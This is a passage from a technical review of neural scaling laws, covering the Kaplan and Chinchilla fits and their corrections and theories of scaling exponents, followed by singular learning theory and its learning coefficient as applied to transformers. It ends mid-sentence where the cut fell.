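L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

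(The parts add up to 1.94 before rounding.) For Gopher the formula gives 1.99. Its larger size reduces the second term to 0.05, but its smaller dataset raises the third to 0.25.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and others recovered the data from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and found that these constants did not fit it well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) repeated the corrected fit on the same data. The table compares the two sets of constants. The last column gives the best split of Chinchilla's computation between N and D, where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β on the curve C = 6ND.

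| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Loss for Chinchilla | Best weights and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 32 billion, 3.0 trillion |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 478 | 2,144 | 0.347 | 0.367 | 1.97 | 74 billion, 1.3 trillion |

The two losses differ by only 0.03, but the recommended model more than doubles in size. With the corrected constants, the formula agrees with Hoffmann's other methods and with the model DeepMind trained.

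Even the corrected formula is only approximate. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, the squared error fell about sixfold, and β ranged mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. Some improvement is inevitable with so many more constants. But they also found that the results depended noticeably on which part of the data they included, so extrapolations over several orders of magnitude may be unreliable.

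### Why the earlier advice was wrong

The advice to favour model size seems odd given Kaplan's own exponents, since the loss falls faster with data than with size, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. Combining the laws for N and D as if they described a single pass over the data would give N ∝ C^0.56, close to Hoffmann's result. The exponent of 0.73 came from a separate analysis of how the loss falls during training.

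Hoffmann and others blamed the learning-rate schedule. Most of Kaplan's runs lowered the learning rate gradually over 250,000 steps, or about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop at that point. This made training on less data look worse than it was, which distorted the comparison between large and small amounts of computation.

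In 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, and independently Tomer Porian and others, traced much of the discrepancy to parts of the model that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count, mainly the embeddings. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 2 layers of width 128 has about 6.4 million embedding weights and only 0.4 million others. A model with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 80 million embedding weights and 1.47 billion others. From the small model to the large one, the total grows about 230-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 3,750-fold. Ignoring the embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with computation. The distortion fades in large models, where embeddings are a tiny share of the total, so a slope fitted to small models does not hold for large ones.

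Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement with transformers of only two layers, without changing the learning-rate schedule. When they counted all the weights, model size and data grew at nearly equal rates. When they left out the embeddings, the exponents were 0.74 for model size and 0.39 for data. These should add up to about 1, because computation is proportional to model size times the amount of data, so this fit is rough. Its size exponent is still very close to Kaplan's.

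Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of their count of model size because this gave much cleaner power laws. A straight line on a logarithmic plot was therefore poor evidence that they had chosen the right variable. They knew that their laws would eventually fail. They calculated that at around 10,000 petaflop-days of training compute, compared with about 3,600 for GPT-3, the loss predicted for their recommended model would fall below the lowest loss that their law for limited data allowed.

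### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-known forecast from a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

to their loss on company code that was not in the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, they extrapolated the curve to predict its final loss. The prediction was very accurate.

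OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from part of a standard programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one task, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast of the loss is therefore not always enough to predict what a model can do.

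Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its data or the constants in the fit. Still, OpenAI made the forecast in advance, with a great deal of money at stake, and extrapolated over four orders of magnitude. The method needed no theory of the exponent b, but the large model's settings had to be about as well tuned as those of the small ones. Rules for scaling learning rates with width may have helped with that, though OpenAI has not said so.

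### The dimension of the data

Theories of scaling exponents mostly came after the measurements. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that theories followed its own results, and that they explained the power law but not why the error eventually levels off.

In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. An image may have thousands of pixels, but natural images vary in far fewer independent ways, so they may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of some lower dimension d. Suppose a network with N weights divides this surface into about N cells and fits a linear function in each. The side of a cell is then about N^(−1/d). A linear function misses a smooth target by roughly the square of that length, and the loss is roughly the square of the miss, so

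L ∝ (N^(−1/d))⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Improvement is slower in higher dimensions because the cells shrink more slowly as N grows. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would require d to be about 53.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on networks trained to imitate random networks, where they could vary d, and the measured exponents matched its predictions. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models, but there they had to estimate d from the hidden layers of trained networks. The exponent for language was already known when they proposed the formula, so the formula could only retrodict it.

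The exponent to be explained has also changed since then. Kaplan's laws have no constant E and imply that the loss would fall to zero with enough weights. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with and without a constant. Including the constant nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the squared error almost tenfold. The corrected Hoffmann exponent of 0.347 would imply a dimension of about 12 instead of 53. Text cannot have both dimensions, so a theory that closely matched the old exponent would not match the new one.

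In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Yasaman Bahri and others include the manifold argument in a broader classification. If the dataset grows while the model stays the same, the loss eventually approaches its limit like 1/D, for the same reason as the squared error in the coin example. If a network gets wider while its dataset stays the same, the loss approaches its infinite-width limit like 1/width. Bahri and others call these cases variance-limited. In the resolution-limited cases, the growing resource is the bottleneck, and the exponent depends on the data, through the manifold's dimension or, in very wide networks, a kernel's eigenvalues.

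The theory predicts the exponents of 1 without requiring any measurement, and experiments on standard architectures agreed with them. But these exponents apply when the other resource is already the bottleneck, a situation engineers try to avoid. In the cases engineers care about, the theory's predictions still depend on a property of the data that is hard to measure.

### Learning discrete skills

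Eric Michaud and others (2023) start from what a model has to learn instead of the geometry of its inputs. They suppose that a language model acquires separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, such as continuing a numbered list. The k-th most common skill is useful in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(1+α)). Training picks up common skills first. If a model has learned the first n, the loss from the missing ones is proportional to

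Σ k^(−(1+α)) over k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

If each skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to the total number of weights, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). Learning a skill also requires a certain number of training examples in which it is useful. In D tokens, skill k is useful about D · k^(−(1+α)) times, so when data is the limit, n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

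The theory predicts how the two exponents are related, which can be checked against published fits. Predicting α also requires measuring how common the skills are.

| Fit | Exponent for size | Predicted exponent for data | Fitted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann, corrected | 0.347 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The predicted data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent, but the fitted data exponent is larger in both Kaplan's fit and the corrected Hoffmann fit. The prediction matched Hoffmann's original constants fairly well, but that match disappeared when the constants were corrected.

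Michaud and others also searched for skills directly. They grouped tokens on which a small language model had similar gradients, and found that the group sizes roughly followed a power law consistent with the measured exponent. They called this finding tentative, and it is weaker now because their exponent for the Pythia models came from the fit without a constant.

The idea works better in artificial problems. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of it for memory models, for a collection of logical tasks that occur at different frequencies, and for networks that learn from a two-layer network whose neurons act as the skills.

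### A solvable model of training

Blake Bordelon and others (2024) derived how a model's loss depends on training time as well as size. They studied gradient descent on a model with N random features, whose training can be calculated exactly. As in kernel theory, the target is a sum of patterns. Pattern k has a strength proportional to k^(−b), which sets how fast the model learns it, and its share of the target is proportional to k^(−a).

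After t steps, training has learned the patterns up to about k = t^(1/b). The rest add up to a loss of about t^(−(a−1)/b). A model with N features can represent only about N patterns, so its loss cannot fall much below N^(−(a−1)). (This holds unless a is very large.) Spending computation well means keeping the two losses about equal, which requires t ∝ N^b. Since the computation is proportional to N times t,

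N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)) and t ∝ C^(b/(1+b))

The strengths have a finite sum only if b is above 1, so training time should grow faster than model size. If b is 1.5 and computation increases tenfold, the model should be 2.5 times larger and train for four times as many steps.

This is the opposite of Kaplan's advice. If someone had published the calculation in 2020, it would have given people a reason to doubt that advice before anyone spent millions of dollars following it. But the calculation appeared two years after Hoffmann's paper, so its general direction was a retrodiction. The match is also loose, since the corrected Hoffmann fit gives nearly equal growth, with exponents of 0.51 for size and 0.49 for data. The features in the model also never change, and Bordelon and others later found that letting them change can improve the exponents.

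### Superposition

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) attribute the power law to a lack of room inside the model. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, which forces the features' directions to overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If the loss comes mostly from interference between overlapping features, it should fall as

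L − E ∝ 1/m

where m is the width of the model. The exponent of 1 depends only weakly on how common the different features are, provided that the model represents nearly all of them.

When a transformer's depth grows in proportion to its width m, its number of weights N grows roughly as m³. A loss proportional to 1/m should then fall as N^(−1/3). The exponent in the corrected Hoffmann fit is 0.347. Liu and others measured overlaps in several families of open language models and found that the models had strong superposition and that their loss fell roughly as 1/m.

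Of the theories for model size, this one comes closest to the measured exponent, and it does not need an exponent measured from the data. But the measured exponent was already public, and the value of one third depends on how engineers happen to scale depth. The two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues offer a rough check because they get wider without getting deeper. N therefore grows no faster than m², and a loss proportional to 1/m would mean an exponent of at least ½. The measured exponent was 0.35 with the usual parametrization and 0.50 with μP. Shallow networks may have other limitations, but most of the models in Hoffmann's comparison resemble the usual parametrization.

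### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues are the first to calculate a scaling exponent for language models from measured properties of text, without a free parameter. They consider the case where only data limits the loss. In their explanation, more data lets a model use words farther back in the text.

- For tokens n positions apart, count how much more or less often each pair occurs than it would by chance. The strongest of these correlations weakens with distance as n^(−c).
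- With P training tokens, random errors in such counts are about 1/√P. A model can detect the correlation only if n^(−c) is larger than this. The farthest useful distance is therefore n* ∝ P^(1/(2c)).
- The entropy of the next token, meaning the uncertainty that remains when one knows the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). A model that makes good use of the last n* tokens has an excess loss of about (n*)^(−γ).

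Putting these together gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2c))

They measured c and γ on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-type and Llama-type transformers on different amounts of this text. The table gives the predicted exponent with its error and 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponents.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
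|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| c (correlation) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2c) | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured on the five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured on the most datasets | 0.149–0.175 (twelve) | 0.147–0.161 (eight) |

For TinyStories, ten times more data should multiply the useful distance by 3.7 and lower the loss by about 35%. The prediction is good for both texts, though the measured exponent for TinyStories gradually falls as larger datasets are added to the fit. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the useful distance approaches the longest context the model can read.

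A more demanding test uses the loss for each context length n separately. These loss curves look very different from one another, but if the theory is right, they should merge into a single curve when each loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2c). They did merge, and for most models the match became visibly worse when the exponents were moved outside their measured ranges. The exception was the Llama-type model, whose curves merged best with c at about 0.65. That value would imply a scaling exponent of 0.25, but the model's total loss still followed the predicted 0.185.

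The calculation depends on training more than the formula suggests. Counting text directly is enough for c, but γ involves far too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of a model trained on the largest dataset. Different architectures gave consistent values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central estimate uses only three points.

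They also fitted γ and the learning curves as straight lines on logarithmic axes, without subtracting the limit of the entropy. The predicted and measured slopes are therefore comparable over the tested range. But omitting such a constant nearly halved the exponent for the Pythia models, so neither slope can be safely extrapolated to much larger datasets.

The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the words within the useful distance. This was true of the GPT-2-type model on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods. The useful distance in their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models read contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions of tokens. An obvious next test would be to publish a predicted exponent for a large web corpus before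 training the models. The theory would still not predict how large those models should be, because it covers only the exponent for data.

### Power laws from data without them

Most of these theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They drew about 50,000 random connections between 8,192 points and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each connection with equal probability. All points have a similar number of connections, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so neither follows a power law. When they trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point, the loss still followed power laws, with an exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

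They then moved towards real language in steps, starting with a bigram model, which generates each token from the previous one alone, using the frequencies of word pairs in English. The next datasets came from one- and two-layer transformers trained on web text. In every experiment in the table, the model that learned from the data was a two-layer transformer with μP.

| Training data | Estimated entropy per token | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
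|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | not given | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of English | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent halves when the data changes from word pairs to text generated by a one-layer transformer, then hardly changes. The data exponent falls more gradually. The structure of the data clearly affects both exponents, although the loss can follow a power law without one in the data.

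The random-walk result fits poorly with the manifold theory, because the points are arbitrary symbols with no obvious surface to lie on, and with the theory of skills, because all transitions are about equally common. It conflicts less with Cagnetta's theory. In a random walk, only the current point matters for predicting the next one, so looking farther back doesn't help. All the improvement comes from better use of that one token, and Cagnetta's theory does not predict how fast that happens. Counting transitions would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers learned more slowly than a method built to count transitions.

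The evidence for power laws here comes from comparing them with exponential curves, which fitted roughly 7 to 24 times worse. Many other curves could fit as well as a power law over the limited range of sizes. Barkeshli and colleagues also report that the random-walk results required a careful hyperparameter search. On a smaller graph with 1,000 points, the size exponent was 0.67 instead of 1.03. The researchers suggest that tuning the optimizer separately for each model size might even remove the power law in N, because small models often fail to learn functions they could represent.

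Simon and colleagues call robust prediction of the exponents across realistic settings the decisive test of any theory of scaling laws, and they hold that no theory can do this yet. Michaud and Bordelon, who have proposed theories of their own, are coauthors and so share this judgement. The paper cites Cagnetta's work as recent progress toward such a prediction. That seems fair, since the work is a start but covers only two small datasets and one of the two main exponents, well short of robust prediction across realistic settings.

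### Whether theory has changed an allocation

Fitted laws have changed how companies divide computation between model size and data at least twice, first towards larger models after Kaplan's paper and then towards more data after Hoffmann's. Developers also refit the laws for their own data. For Llama 3, Meta ran small experiments in 2024 and extrapolated that the best model for its computation budget would have 402 billion weights and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per weight instead of the 20 used for Chinchilla. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. For smaller models, the cost of running them matters more than the cost of training them, so Meta trained its model with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than would give the lowest loss for the same training computation.

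None of the theories of exponents appears to have changed such a decision. Simon and colleagues say that theory already helps practitioners, and one of their examples is scaling laws that guide the use of computation, but they mean the empirical laws.

μP might still change the allocation indirectly. In small experiments with it, Barkeshli and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.42 and the best amount of data as C^0.58. The number of tokens per weight should then rise by about 45% for every tenfold increase in computation. They call the evidence preliminary, and their comparison with the usual parametrization also changed the context length and the batch size.

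Theory has more directly influenced the choice of training data. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and others calculated, for a simple classifier, that discarding the least useful examples could make the error fall faster than a power law. The calculation also implied that it is better to keep the hardest examples when data are plentiful and the easiest when they are scarce. The researchers then confirmed on several image datasets that discarding examples can beat the power law. Engineers could act on this prediction, but doing so requires a good way to rank the examples, which the theory does not provide.

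## Singular learning theory

Scaling laws describe a model by its number of weights, but two networks of the same size can learn functions of very different complexity. Singular learning theory measures complexity by the learning coefficient instead. The coefficient is lower when the weights near a solution can change more without raising the loss. Sumio Watanabe introduced it in 2001, in work on Bayesian statistics. Since 2023, researchers at the University of Melbourne and at Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit, have applied it to trained neural networks.

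### Why the usual statistics fails

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the output. If the nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output either. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect, so its incoming weights can take any values.

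The problem arises even in a model with two weights that predicts y = w₁w₂x when the true relationship is y = 0 plus noise. Every point with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is a perfect solution, so the solutions form a cross. Apart from constants, the expected loss is w₁²w₂².

The standard theory of large samples assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different weights give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best weights. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution around a single point as data accumulate. To calculate how much probability lies near that point, statisticians take the logarithm of the determinant of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is w₁²w₂², every second derivative is zero where both weights are zero, so the determinant is zero and has no logarithm. Models that are not regular, including neural networks, are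 called singular.

### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's solution was to measure how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply this to the surroundings of a single solution w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

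where c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model with d weights, λ = d/2 and m = 1. Each direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds ½ to λ. A direction in which it rises only as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. Halving a small ε takes about λ more bits to specify the weights, so the coefficient is a kind of description length, as in compression bounds.

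The posterior is proportional to the prior p(w) times exp(−nL(w)), and the free energy F is minus the logarithm of the total of this product over all weights. Watanabe proved that for large n

F = −log ∫ p(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

The term nL(w*) measures how well the best weights fit the data, and the terms with λ and m are a penalty for complexity. The same formula holds for each region of weight space, and the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

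The formula also gives the expected error on new data. F is the total loss of a Bayesian forecaster who predicts the n examples one at a time and updates the posterior after each. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the amount by which F grows, on average, when n increases by one. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n,

expected loss on a new example ≈ lowest possible loss + λ/n

A network with a million weights and a learning coefficient of 10,000 would have the same excess error as a regular model with 20,000 weights.

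If the loss is a product of powers w₁^(2a) · w₂^(2b), the weights give the values 1/(2a) and 1/(2b). The coefficient λ is the smaller value, and m is the number of weights that give it. For the loss w₁²w₂², both values are ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For other losses, mathematicians first change variables until the loss has this form. The table compares the complexity penalty for w₁²w₂² at n = 1,000 with that of a regular model whose loss is w₁² + w₂². The last column gives the exact free energy if the prior is uniform over the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1.

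| Loss | λ | m | λ log n | (m − 1) log log n | Penalty | Exact free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The formula is fairly accurate here, but only when it includes the log log n term, which more than halves the singular model's penalty. If two regions of a network's weights had these shapes and fitted the data equally well, the singular one would have about 160 times the posterior probability of the other.

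### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have derived exact coefficients for only a few kinds of model. For the rest, Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate based on random samples near the trained weights w*:

estimate of λ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*. Each sampling step combines a gradient step on a small batch, as in SGD, with this pull and random noise. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, the amount this direction should add to λ.

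Lau and colleagues tested the estimate on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities and whose exact coefficients Miki Aoyagi had derived. They generated 545 random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely followed the exact values. However, they had to retune the sampler for each range of sizes. If its steps are too small, it underestimates the coefficient, and if they are too large, the calculation can blow up. When the sampler wanders into a region of lower loss, the estimate can even be negative. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the sampler needed tuning to be stable. (Grokking is the sudden improvement of a network on new data long after it has memorized its training data.)

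Nobody knows the true coefficient of an ordinary nonlinear network, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models instead of relying on the values themselves. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss was close to zero. Practitioners already knew how these settings affect accuracy, so the result was a retrodiction. Sharpness had a similar success earlier, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is similar to the sharpness measures from PAC-Bayes theory. Those measures usually add normally distributed noise to the weights, whereas the sampler follows the actual shape of the loss.

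### Pentagons and hexagons

The most precise prediction from the theory concerns the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which a network with 18 weights must pass six numbers, only one of them nonzero at a time, through two hidden neurons and reproduce them. The weights assign each input an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes at certain regular polygons formed by these arrows, and derived the coefficients and losses of several of them.

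| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, which ignores one input | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the missing input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon has three more numbers to be fixed than the plain pentagon, two for the additional arrow and one for the constant added to its output. Each adds ½ to the coefficient. With few examples, the pentagon's lower complexity penalty gives it the lower free energy. The hexagon's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while its additional penalty grows only as 1.5 log n, so the posterior should eventually switch to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch would happen at about 600 examples.

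Chen and colleagues then drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and found that the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. This is a numerical prior prediction, because the formula was much older than the experiment and the coefficients came from a derivation. They caution against relying much on the agreement below 400 examples, where it was hard to tell which polygon a posterior sample belonged to.

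SGD behaved differently when Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near a square or from posterior samples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimated coefficient rose as the loss fell. But they never observed the change from pentagon to hexagon, although 1,000 examples is well past the switching point. Some runs went from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. That solution has the same coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the formula does not explain why SGD would end up there. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier of high loss may separate the pentagon from the hexagon, or that the change is very unlikely at any one step.

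They therefore proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever SGD moves from one kind of solution to another, the posterior makes the same change at some number of examples. The reverse need not be true. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the changes they saw in training and is inconclusive for two.

### Stages of training

In larger networks, researchers have mostly used the coefficient as a measuring tool. This is the basis of developmental interpretability, which tries to understand a network from how its internal structure forms during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, made only of attention heads, the parts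 of a transformer that let each token draw on earlier ones. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input.

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of estimates, divided training into stages wherever it levelled off, and used separate measurements to find out what changed in each stage. The language model went through five stages. It first learned which tokens follow each other, then common phrases. It then developed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the final stage, the model converged. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialized in the kind of rules it had seen in training.

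Most stages, though not all, matched a clear change in behaviour, and other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression model, simpler statistics based on second derivatives did not show clear boundaries between stages. Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic had already described in 2022 how induction heads form, so finding them again was a retrodiction. The theory did not predict which stages would occur or when. In the simplest kind of Bayesian transition, the loss falls and the coefficient rises, but the coefficient fell during some of these stages. Hoogland and colleagues describe the connection to Bayesian learning as an analogy that motivated their method.

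Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same kind of language model one attention head at a time. They let the sampler change only that head's weights, and sometimes also replaced the data. They grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves over training, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had identified separately. Heads with low coefficients followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. Second-layer heads with high coefficients had memorized many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

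Wang and colleagues used this method to predict the direction of some effects in advance. Code often repeats names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on ordinary text and multigram heads to have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. The model's two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the ordinary training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, so they predicted that it specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. They then disabled each head in turn and found that, without this one, the model's predictions worsened most in places that tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

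Wang and colleagues also found signs of a previously unknown circuit. They used text from a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams, to measure how much information each head held about these. First-layer heads lost some of this information during training, but disabling them still mainly damaged multigram predictions. They inferred that these heads had begun to combine with the second layer to predict more complex multigrams, and other interpretability methods supported this.

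### Steering a network through its data

More recent work studies how a network's structure would respond to different data. Suppose a small change to the mix of training data changes the loss from L to L + h·ΔL, where h is the size of the change. For any quantity A that one can measure on the samples, such as the loss when only one head's weights vary, the rate of change of its average is

−nβ · covariance(A, ΔL)

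This rate is called a susceptibility. Researchers estimate the covariance from samples around the original model, without retraining the network. Garrett Baker and others introduced the method for small language models in 2025. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Andrew Gordon and others grouped patterns in text that drew similar responses from the parts of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They found 510 interpretable clusters, of which 50.8% matched features from sparse autoencoders, a separate method for splitting a network's activity into recognizable parts. The clusters remained coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

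In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet use the susceptibilities to find a change in the training data that should produce a desired change in structure. By giving some training examples more weight, they made the induction circuit of a small language model form earlier or later. They also trained networks to recognize balanced brackets, a task that two algorithms solve equally well on the training data. By targeting the algorithms' learning coefficients, they influenced which one the network learned. These are prior predictions about training, and the most practical results of the theory so far. However, they concern small models, and the method assumes that SGD finds the solutions the Bayesian posterior favours.

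Also in 2025, Einar Urdshals and others tested the link between the coefficient and description length on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compressed the models, for example by rounding the weights to fewer bits, and found that the coefficient correlated closely with how much compression a model could tolerate. The theory had led them to expect this correlation, but it did not predict the numerical values. The largest network studied with these methods seems to be a reward model with 9 billion weights, which scores another model's answers.

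### A test from outside the group

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at UCLA, compared the theory with standard interpretability methods on a larger scale in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, predicts closing brackets. They first found 26 components involved in the task by intervening on the network, without using the theory. Then they measured the loss around all 144 of the network's components (attention heads and the blocks between them) at 154 points in training.

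At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of disabling it. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced that component's effect with the typical effect across all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared.

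They also counted the directions in which changing a component's weights clearly raises the loss, which is closer to what the learning coefficient should measure. This count distinguished components better. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of disabling a component outside the bracket circuit, but 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components became more important by having stronger effects along directions that already mattered, which a count cannot detect.

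Their most serious criticism is that, with standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was not measuring the region immediately around the trained weights. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the pull determined the samples almost entirely and the loss hardly affected them.

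Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples inside a region where the predictions barely changed. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic, and corrections beyond ordinary curvature typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. Flat directions still lowered the coefficient, but more complicated singularities, which require Watanabe's mathematics, had almost no effect. The estimate also kept growing as they reduced the noise, because there was no clear gap between steep and flat directions, so no single number stood out as the coefficient for this model.

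These results cover one model and one task. They make it doubtful that a coefficient estimated with the standard sampler, in a model of this size, is the quantity in Watanabe's theorems, but they don't overturn the findings in small transformers, where separate measurements confirmed the stages and the types of heads. Outside deep learning, statisticians have chosen between models, including models of how COVID-19 spreads, using a criterion that Watanabe derived from the same theory. No published recipe for training a large language model appears to use the coefficient.

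### Whether the theory explains generalization

Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus has made the strongest case for singular learning theory over older approaches. His series of posts, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, argues that classical learning theory rests on the wrong assumptions and uses the wrong measures. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity describe a whole class of functions, whereas the learning coefficient describes a particular solution and depends on the data, so the random-label experiment does not rule it out. A reader replied that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that the neural tangent kernel had done this better. The published record supports the reader, since Lee and colleagues predicted whole training curves of wide networks, while singular learning theory's most precise success concerns the posterior of a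 model with 18 weights.

The published summary of Hoogland's (2025) talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, claims that the theory explains why neural networks generalize. Skalse (2023) had already denied this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with low learning coefficients. It does not show that the functions that occur in the real world have low coefficients, which they must for such a learner to generalize well from limited data.

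The counterexample in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that can represent only polynomials of degree four or less. It has more parameters than it needs and meets the conditions of Watanabe's theorems, as neural networks are thought to, so those conditions cannot explain what is special about neural networks. One reader objected that many parameter settings give the zero function, so it was not obvious which polynomials had the lowest learning coefficients.

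Lau and colleagues concede much of the point and add an example of their own. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1:

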